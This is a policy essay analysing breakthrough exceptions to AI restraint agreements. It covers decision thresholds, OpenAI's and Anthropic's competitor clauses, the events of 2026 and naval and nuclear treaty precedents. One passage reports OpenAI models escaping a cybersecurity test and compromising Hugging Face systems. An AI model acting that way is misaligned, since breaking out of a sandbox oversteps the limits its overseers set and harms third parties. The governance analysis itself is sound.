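# Who may declare that a rival's AI breakthrough suspends a restraint agreement

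## What a breakthrough exception is and what must be decided

A restraint agreement is a commitment by AI companies or states to slow, cap or halt the development of artificial intelligence. Suppose seven parties have each promised not to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and all seven have kept the promise for a year. Then one of them reports that a rival outside the agreement is about to automate AI research. It believes that within months the rival will have AI systems that design and train their own successors with hardly any human help. If the report is right, the rival may soon be far ahead of all seven. The party that made the report wants to go back to training at full speed. The other six do not know whether the report is right, and the agreement may or may not give them a say in whether that party resumes training.

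A breakthrough exception lets the parties to a restraint agreement suspend some or all of their restraint because a rival has advanced or is about to. The rival is the company or state whose progress would justify the suspension, and it may be a member of the agreement. The invoking party is the party that formally claims the exception applies. The decider is whoever has the final say on that claim.

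The main reason to include such a rule is that some parties may not sign without it. Even people who want AI to slow down attach conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for a slower pace and also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But making the exception easier to use also weakens the cap. If any party can suspend whenever it feels nervous, the cap barely constrains anyone.

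### Suspension, withdrawal, expiry and breach

When a party withdraws from an agreement, its duties end and inspectors lose their access. If it wants to return, it has to rejoin on whatever terms the others then offer. Arms control treaties commonly allow this kind of withdrawal. Under a breakthrough exception, the party remains a member while the cap is suspended. It still reports on its training runs and admits inspectors, and it has to observe the cap again when the suspension ends. The difference matters most to a party that fears a rival has made a breakthrough but isn't sure. If the agreement allows only withdrawal, that party has to either keep observing the cap or leave the agreement over a rumour.

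Some agreements are designed to end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as proof that the technology is safe. OpenAI has proposed such a condition for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the two principles from the company's essay of 30 November: there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Those limits loosen when safety work has caught up, whereas a breakthrough exception loosens them because a rival has moved ahead, even though the safeguards have not improved. The parties therefore cannot just reuse the test they wrote for the agreement's planned end.

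Suspension can also be a punishment. When one member cheats, the others may stop honouring their side until it complies again. But a breakthrough need not involve cheating. A rival outside the agreement has promised nothing, and a rival inside may make its breakthrough legally, for example by finding a training method so efficient that it stays far below the cap. The evidence also differs. Inspectors can prove a breach by showing how much computing power a member used, while proving a breakthrough means estimating what a rival's systems can do, often from outside and often before the systems have done it. For cases where a member gains a breakthrough by secretly exceeding the cap, a careful drafter will want separate procedures for the breach and the breakthrough, since the other members may need to respond to the danger well before anyone has proved the breach.

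### Six powers that can go to different hands

Deciding whether a rival's AI breakthrough suspends a restraint agreement involves six powers, and the agreement can give each one to a different person or body.

| Power | What its holder decides | Possible holders |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the claim | Whether a suspected breakthrough goes forward for a formal decision | Any one party; any two parties together; an inspector |
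| Establish the facts | What the rival can do now, how soon it could do more, and how sure anyone can be | The invoking party; a joint technical panel; an outside evaluator |
| Authorise suspension | Whether those facts meet the test in the agreement | The invoking party; five of the seven by vote; an independent body |
| Set the scope | Which limits loosen, by how much, for whom and for how long | The drafters, in advance; the decider, case by case |
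| End the suspension | When the cap applies again | The drafters, through a fixed expiry date; the parties by vote |
| Review afterwards | Whether the claim was honest and the decision sound, and what follows if not | An auditor; all the parties together |

The decider is whoever holds the power to authorise suspension, but another body may in effect make the decision. Suppose the agreement obliges the parties to suspend it whenever a technical panel finds that a rival has automated half of its research. The panel's finding then settles the matter, and the vote that follows is a formality. Conversely, a panel with a broad mandate has very little power if it sees only what the invoking party chooses to show it.

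The scope of a suspension probably deserves more attention than a hurried drafter will give it. A suspension could double the cap or abolish it, and it could free only the invoking party or all seven. Freeing only the invoking party may not be the smaller step it appears to be, because it gives the other six a second competitor to worry about, and the next party to invoke the exception may well name the first as the rival.

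Ending a suspension is awkward because training can't be undone. A party that trained above the cap for three months still has the resulting model when the cap returns, so the agreement has to settle whether that party may use it. The voting rule can also make a suspension hard to end. If starting and ending a suspension each take five of seven votes, three parties that want to keep their new freedom can block the other four from ending it.

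The power to review a breakthrough claim is the easiest to leave out, because review happens after the emergency is over. But the parties would learn from review how often breakthrough claims turn out to be true, and any sensible rule about evidence depends on that rate.

Anyone given one of these powers will have a stake in how it is used. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this problem for AI restraint in general, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive was proposing a slowdown. Any claim of a breakthrough will raise the same suspicion. The leading company gains from a cap that keeps it ahead, while a company just behind gains from an early suspension. Each may honestly read the same ambiguous evidence in the way that suits it.

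### Two errors and a threshold

The decider's mistake can be a false alarm, in which the parties suspend restraint although the rival has made no breakthrough that justifies it, or a missed emergency, in which they keep restraint in place although the rival has made one. Governments have made both kinds of mistake about weapons. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had and was alarmed by a "missile gap" that did not exist. But in the 1940s the Soviet Union built a nuclear weapon faster than the Americans expected, and in the 1970s and 1980s Western intelligence services failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme.

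F is the harm from a false alarm. It includes the safety work that the parties no longer have time for, the danger from models they train in a hurry, and the difficulty of getting everybody back under the cap. M is the harm from a missed emergency, in which the parties stay under the cap while a rival pulls ahead. Both are measured against the right decision in the same circumstances, so the harm from a right decision is zero.

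| | The breakthrough is real | There is no breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend restraint | 0 | F |
| Keep restraint | M | 0 |

Now write p for the probability that the breakthrough is real. Suspending is a mistake only if it is not real, so the expected cost of suspending is (1 − p)F. Keeping the cap is a mistake only if it is real, so the expected cost of keeping it is pM. Suspension does less expected harm when

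(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M). Dividing by F + M gives the threshold probability, the point above which suspending does less expected harm than keeping the cap:

**p\* = F / (F + M)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed emergency to the harm from a false alarm. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. The worse a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm, the less certain the parties need to be before they act.

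For the seven parties, let F = 1 and M = 4, so that missing a real emergency is four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone examines the evidence. That is below the threshold, so without further evidence the cap should stay. But each party has its own evidence, such as intelligence reports, the rival's published results or its chip purchases. Assume this evidence points to a breakthrough 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none.

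It helps to imagine 1,000 claims. A hundred are true and 900 are false. One party's evidence will signal a breakthrough in 80 of the true cases and in 180 of the false ones, which makes 260 positive signals. Of those 260, 80 are right, or about 31%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

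A single positive signal therefore lifts the probability from 10% to about 31%, past the 20% threshold. A single negative signal lowers it to under 3%. (The other parties have signals too, and a vote is one way to combine them.)

On these numbers, suspending on one positive signal is the right policy, even though more than two thirds of the suspensions will be mistaken. Over the 1,000 claims, it leads to 180 false alarms with a loss of 1 each and 20 missed emergencies with a loss of 4 each, for a total loss of 260. The total would be 400 if the decider refused every claim and 900 if the decider granted every claim.

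All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The conclusion that one signal is enough is fairly fragile. With the other figures unchanged, it fails if a missed emergency is less than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, or if fewer than about one claim in 17 is true. A rule that lets parties make claims without risking anything could easily push the share of true ones below that. The formula also covers only a choice between full, immediate suspension and none. It leaves out a partial suspension and a week's delay to collect better evidence, each of which would have its own drawbacks.

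People disagree most about F and M. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. On a view like that, F is enormous and M may be close to zero, because a second reckless developer does not make the first any less dangerous. If suspension does no good even when the breakthrough is real, M is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no evidence could justify using the exception. Someone who most fears an authoritarian state having the most powerful AI will put M far higher and act on much weaker evidence.

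M also depends on how tight the restraint is. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has argued that, for AI that improves itself, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. If he is right, M is small and F is large under a mild speed limit, and the parties should demand strong evidence before suspending it. A complete halt might call for a lower threshold of evidence, since a party that has stopped development has more to lose if a rival continues.

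The seven parties may also have different values of F and M. A false alarm hurts all of them, but the party invoking the exception may count only the damage to itself. If it counts a quarter of F and all of M, its own threshold drops from 20% to about 6%. It would then want to suspend on the 10% starting probability alone, before looking at any evidence. A party could reason this way in good faith, so it matters who decides even when every party is honest.

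### AI restraint in late 2026

The cap on the seven parties is hypothetical. The real efforts of 2026 are an employee statement, some proposals, a voluntary accord, a diplomatic channel and a few measures that companies have imposed on themselves.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research. It doesn't propose a cap, an exception to one, or anyone to decide when an exception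 applies. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that the companies should start designing mechanisms for pacing research voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. As outlined, the steps include no rule for suspending the limits when a rival advances, and they give nobody the authority to apply one. The evaluators come closest to holding one of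 the six powers, that of establishing the facts. But they would work inside the companies that had agreed to restraint, so they could confirm that a member was keeping its word but could not observe a rival that had stayed out.

The same month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose wording differs mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms. One government could conceivably use the channel to raise a claim with the other, or to ask about an alarming report before acting on it. But the announced terms give nobody authority to decide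 anything, and they don't specify whether a rival's rapid progress would count as an incident. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within a week the US president was turning down calls for closer cooperation.

An exception meant to reassure the United States could stop China from signing the agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A clause that lets the United States suspend its restraint whenever a Chinese laboratory catches up would look like such a deal to China, because the Americans would speed up again each time China closed the gap.

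On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Neither account mentions any limit on how fast the companies may develop AI. Without a limit, an exception would have nothing to suspend, although one company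 could raise an alarm with the others at the regular meetings.

Amodei's November sequel, which sets out five principles for legislation, goes furthest towards naming a decider. One principle is a legal waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Another is a set of capability thresholds, applied by a qualified agency that could stop a company from training a model whose safeguards had not kept up (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). The agency's job is to impose restraint, and Parekh's summary of the principles includes no procedure for lifting a block or shortening a wait because a rival has advanced. By Parekh's account, OpenAI's essay of the same day mentions no government role or enforcement.

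Amodei has a different answer to the worry about rivals, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The United States, he argues, has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true for now, but Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. Even if each day of waiting shortened the lead by a full day, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only between a sixth and a half of it. But the wait would apply again to each significantly more capable model. A breakthrough exception is for the case where the lead has gone and Amodei's answer no longer works.

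In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted two limited restraints. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic adopted them on its own, so it can presumably drop them without anyone's agreement, because a rival has pulled ahead or for any other reason.

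## When each company judges for itself

Several AI companies already state in their safety policies what they may do if a rival moves ahead. These policies are voluntary promises about how each company tests and protects its own models. The clauses about rivals are self-judging, meaning that the party that wants the exception also decides whether its conditions are met. For example, OpenAI itself decides whether it may loosen its safeguards, and Anthropic whether it still has to wait.

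The two companies' rules differ most when a company can't tell how far its rivals have progressed. In that case, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, while Anthropic has no duty to delay.

### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines a High and a Critical level for each. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development of a Critical one. It has to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. For AI research, Critical means a superhuman research agent, or AI that for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

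Section 4.3 is the exception. It covers the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a system endangers everybody whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm than before. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on these conditions:

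- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than the exception the seven parties might write. A rival that is merely close doesn't count, and a rival's breakthrough in AI research would not affect OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, which sets a minimum, though a very low one if the rival has no safeguards. The outside assessors OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could check only OpenAI's safeguards, not the rival's.

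It is unclear whether OpenAI could use the clause to lift a halt on development. The framework lists the halt among its "safeguard guidelines", so the company could argue that it can adjust the halt like any other safeguard. For an ordinary release, OpenAI's advisers consider the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when they judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking section 4.3, and so without a public acknowledgement.

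Section 4.3 refers only to "we", so the framework's general procedure applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

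The chief executive of the company that wants the exception therefore makes the decision. Only the company's own directors can overrule it, and it stands unless they act. The framework allows the advisory group to consult outside experts but does not require it to.

Fortune (2025) reported that the change divided AI safety and security experts when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is too permissive, relies on indicators that nobody can measure and has a "built-in escape hatch". The measurement objection seems to me the most serious for a competitor clause, because OpenAI would have to apply the same indicators to a rival's model, which it cannot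 test.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, makes its strictest promise conditional on Anthropic being ahead. The promise, in Appendix A, covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress reached twice the fastest pace it had sustained without much AI help, and automation plausibly explained much of the increase.

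Suppose Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty begins only if there is clear evidence, but it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a change in Anthropic's belief is enough to end it.

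Appendix A also covers the case where competitors have highly capable models or soon will. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. Because this duty depends on every competitor, Appendix A does not require Anthropic to wait if five of six rivals are careful and the sixth is not.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic (2026), in its notes on the April revision, adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though any company can do so with or without a policy.

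Appendix A does not specify who at Anthropic makes the finding about competitors. Under the rest of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it. The officer and the chief executive together have the final say on risk assessments and the development plans that follow from them, so presumably they would also decide whether Anthropic had lost its lead.

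Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the officer approve the report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if the company, in deciding to go ahead, relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

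On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because two bodies must approve the report. But Anthropic could avoid it by justifying its decision differently. After losing its lead, it might argue that the benefits of a new model outweigh the risks, and then only the chief executive and the officer would need to approve. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether the argument about competitors played a "major role". And because the approval is for the report, which can cover models already in use, it is unclear whether training would have to wait for it.

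The trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. A party to an agreement with six others could not rewrite its own exception in this way.

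### Which way doubt cuts

The seven-party example, with its 10% starting probability and 20% threshold, lets us compare the two standards. Neither company gives a number for its standard, so suppose that "rigorously confirm" means being 95% sure of a breakthrough and "clear evidence" means being 95% sure there is none. Suppose also that both standards apply to the same restraint, which simplifies the real policies considerably.

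| What the company has learned | Chance of a breakthrough | OpenAI's standard | Anthropic's standard | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative signal | Under 3% | Keep restraint | Keep restraint | Keep restraint |
| Nothing yet | 10% | Keep restraint | Free to proceed | Keep restraint |
| One positive signal | About 31% | Keep restraint | Free to proceed | Suspend restraint |
| Four positive signals, no negative ones | About 97% | Free to proceed | Free to proceed | Suspend restraint |

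The last row is calculated from the odds that the breakthrough is real, which start at 1 to 9. Each positive signal multiplies the odds by four, because it is four times as likely when the breakthrough is real as when it is not. Three signals bring the odds to 64 to 9, or about 88%, which is short of 95%. A fourth brings them to 256 to 9, or about 97%. This calculation requires the signals to be independent, and four reports about a secretive rival could easily come from the same rumour.

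OpenAI's standard therefore risks missed emergencies, and Anthropic's risks false alarms. With these numbers, Anthropic's standard does better if the company always checks one signal. The company would then suspend the agreement on every positive signal and keep restraint otherwise, which is the policy that loses 260 over 1,000 cases. OpenAI's standard would never permit suspension on one signal, so it would lose 400.

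But a company under Anthropic's standard can choose not to investigate. If it puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10%, it is free to proceed, since it is only 90% sure that there is none. If it never investigated, it would always suspend the agreement, and the loss would be 900. A company that wants to go ahead has a reason to avoid evidence that its rivals are far behind. Under OpenAI's standard, the same company has to find evidence of a breakthrough first. A drafter who prefers Anthropic's wording could reduce the problem by requiring a proper investigation before the duty to delay can lapse.

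Anthropic's standard is also hard to satisfy because it concerns every competitor at once. Suppose there are six rivals and Anthropic is 98% sure that each one is not close. If the six estimates are independent, it can be only about 89% sure that none is close. Companies seldom know much about what their rivals have not released, so most real cases will probably fall in the uncertain middle of the table. OpenAI could then rarely use its exception, and Anthropic's promise to delay would rarely bind.

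### The change of February 2026

Anthropic adopted this approach on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic says the earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

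Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all the developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research or advance the public benefit. The pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

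The obvious objection is that a company's promise to stop if its models are unsafe no longer binds it when rivals are close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Each of the seven parties could say, perhaps correctly, that its own pause would achieve little while the other six carried on, and then none would pause.

Anthropic hopes that conditional promises can also strengthen safety measures. If its competitors demonstrate strong measures, it has to match them, and competitors with similar clauses would have to match Anthropic. But one company has to go first, and the others have to believe its demonstration. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. The companies could also agree to pause together, although competition law may complicate that.

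The research organisation GovAI defends the change, with reservations, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It thinks that whether the update does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how the others react.

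The earlier promise also had exceptions. The first version, from 2023, allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Under a footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In both versions, the safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic found that a rival had created the danger. Since February 2026, the duty to delay has applied only if Anthropic finds that no rival is close.

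GovAI's point about honesty is a good reason for a company to admit that it won't stay paused while its rivals race ahead, but it isn't a reason for uncertainty about those rivals to end the pause. Anthropic could have promised to delay until it had good evidence that a competitor was close. That would have addressed much of its own argument while leaving the burden of proof on the company that wanted to proceed.

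### Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI's charter

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind doesn't have to confirm a particular danger or establish who is ahead.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, defines danger partly by comparison with other models. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Once a rival has released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta could argue, without invoking an exception, that its own model is no longer unique and belongs at a lower level. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available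 in 2021. A rival's new release doesn't change that baseline, and a restraint agreement could fix a date in the same way.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to agreements in each case. OpenAI would still have to judge how close the rival was and whether it was safety-conscious enough to qualify for help, and it could go on competing while it was unsure. OpenAI's *Safety* page still linked to the charter in November 2026.

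### Whether any company has used its clause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had rated its earlier models only High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the break-in.

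OpenAI responded by tightening its controls and pausing work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 3 September it released Astra with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

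None of these announcements invoked the competitor clause. This is modest evidence that OpenAI does not treat the clause as a convenient excuse to avoid delays, since it accepted them while its rivals carried on. But the delays were short, and the company decided for itself when it had reached the threshold and when its safeguards were good enough to proceed. The disagreement in July concerned its own models, which it could test as much as it liked, and it would have much less evidence for a finding about a rival's models.

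The April 2025 clause appears to be still in force. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Almost four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and its safety page had listed no new version by 9 November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how the company complies with Californian and European law, contains no competitor exception.

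If OpenAI used its clause, the public should find out, because one of the conditions is that OpenAI acknowledge the change. Anthropic has no matching duty to announce that it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In its July policy, Anthropic still says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, has not yet arisen. If Anthropic changed its mind, outsiders might first learn of it from a Risk Report several months later.

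## When each state judges for itself

Governments wrote self-judging clauses into treaties decades before AI companies put them into safety policies. A few of those governments later invoked the clauses, and their cases show how states use the power to release themselves and what the other parties can do in response.

### The supreme-interests clause

Most arms control treaties share a withdrawal clause that goes back to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The clause began as something close to a breakthrough exception. A 1962 American and British draft would have let a party withdraw if a state outside the treaty, most likely China, tested a weapon. The Soviet Union objected, and the negotiators settled on vaguer words. A party may withdraw if "it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country.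 No party withdrew when China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The same formula appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states agreed not to have nuclear weapons. A state that wants to leave the NPT must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events. The events must be extraordinary, relevant and grave, but the words "it decides" let the withdrawing state judge whether they meet all three conditions. The other parties have no power to reject its explanation.

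Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys eight international agreements on weapons and the environment and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. These agreements mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly hold a party to the cap while inspectors investigate it for cheating.

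The clause provides for withdrawal but not for suspension. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and alleged American violations. The treaty had no procedure for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea is the only state that has invoked the NPT's clause. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a demand for special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's custodians, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider.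 After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice one day before it would have taken effect.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and argued that only one day remained of the three months' notice it had given in 1993. Other governments said it had to give a new three months' notice. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

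Clearer drafting could have settled whether time already served on a suspended withdrawal notice still counts. The harder problem is that the state invoking the withdrawal clause was itself the one breaking out. An AI developer that had secretly made a breakthrough might likewise accuse a rival of making one, to get legal cover to continue. If the clause let each party judge for itself, the others would have to accept the suspension or punish the developer for using a right they had granted.

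### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect six months later. Bush said the treaty hindered the United States in protecting its people from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts.

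This is closer to a breakthrough exception, since the danger came from states outside the treaty. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed a party to withdraw in exceptional circumstances, so the argument was about whether the United States was wise to leave. Nobody had the authority to decide whether its reason for leaving met the terms of the withdrawal clause. The clause refers to events that "have jeopardized" a country's supreme interests, whereas Bush was relying on attacks that had not happened.

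The same question would come up immediately in an AI agreement, because a party will usually want to act before its rival's breakthrough is complete. If the parties want a forecast to count, they should write that into the clause and specify how soon and how likely the breakthrough must be.

### The escalator clause of 1936

The closest historical precedent is the escalator clause of the London Naval Treaty of 1936. The United States, Britain and France agreed not to build battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan, a major naval rival, had given notice in December 1934 that it would end the older Washington Naval Treaty, as the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) confirms. It did not join the new treaty either, so it remained free to build what it liked.

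Article 25 dealt with that risk in four steps:

1. The exception became available if a power outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits.
2. A party that wanted to exceed the limits had to notify the others, stating precisely how far it proposed to go and why.
3. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart from the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.

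The clause was triggered by a fact about a ship, but each party judged for itself how far it needed to exceed the limits for its national security. The equivalent clause in the London treaty of 1930 was less strict. A party needed only to believe that an outsider's shipbuilding materially affected its security, and it could then notify the others and build more ships without waiting.

The 1936 treaty did not assign anyone to establish whether an outsider had broken the limits. That gap became important two years later.

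On 7 February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or intended to build, ships beyond the limits (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February the three governments had each asked Japan for assurances that the reports were unfounded. The British note set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not reply by then, or its reply lacked the requested information, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits or had authorised ships that would (Manawatu Standard, *Text of Notes*, 1938).

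Japan refused on 12 February. According to the Press Association's *Details Refused*, it saw no logic in inferring forbidden ships from its silence and objected to being accused of breaking a treaty it had never signed. Japan also had an innocent explanation for its silence: its navy was smaller than the British and American ones, and a weaker power has more reason to keep its plans secret.

In early March there was still a chance to avoid escalation. The Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office what assurances would be enough. The British wanted Japan to state that it was not building beyond the limits and did not intend to. They also wanted maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and a warning of any change. They thought it best to invoke the clause without delay and keep talking during the three months before it took effect. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary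 of State* reported this, along with France's statement that it had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships.

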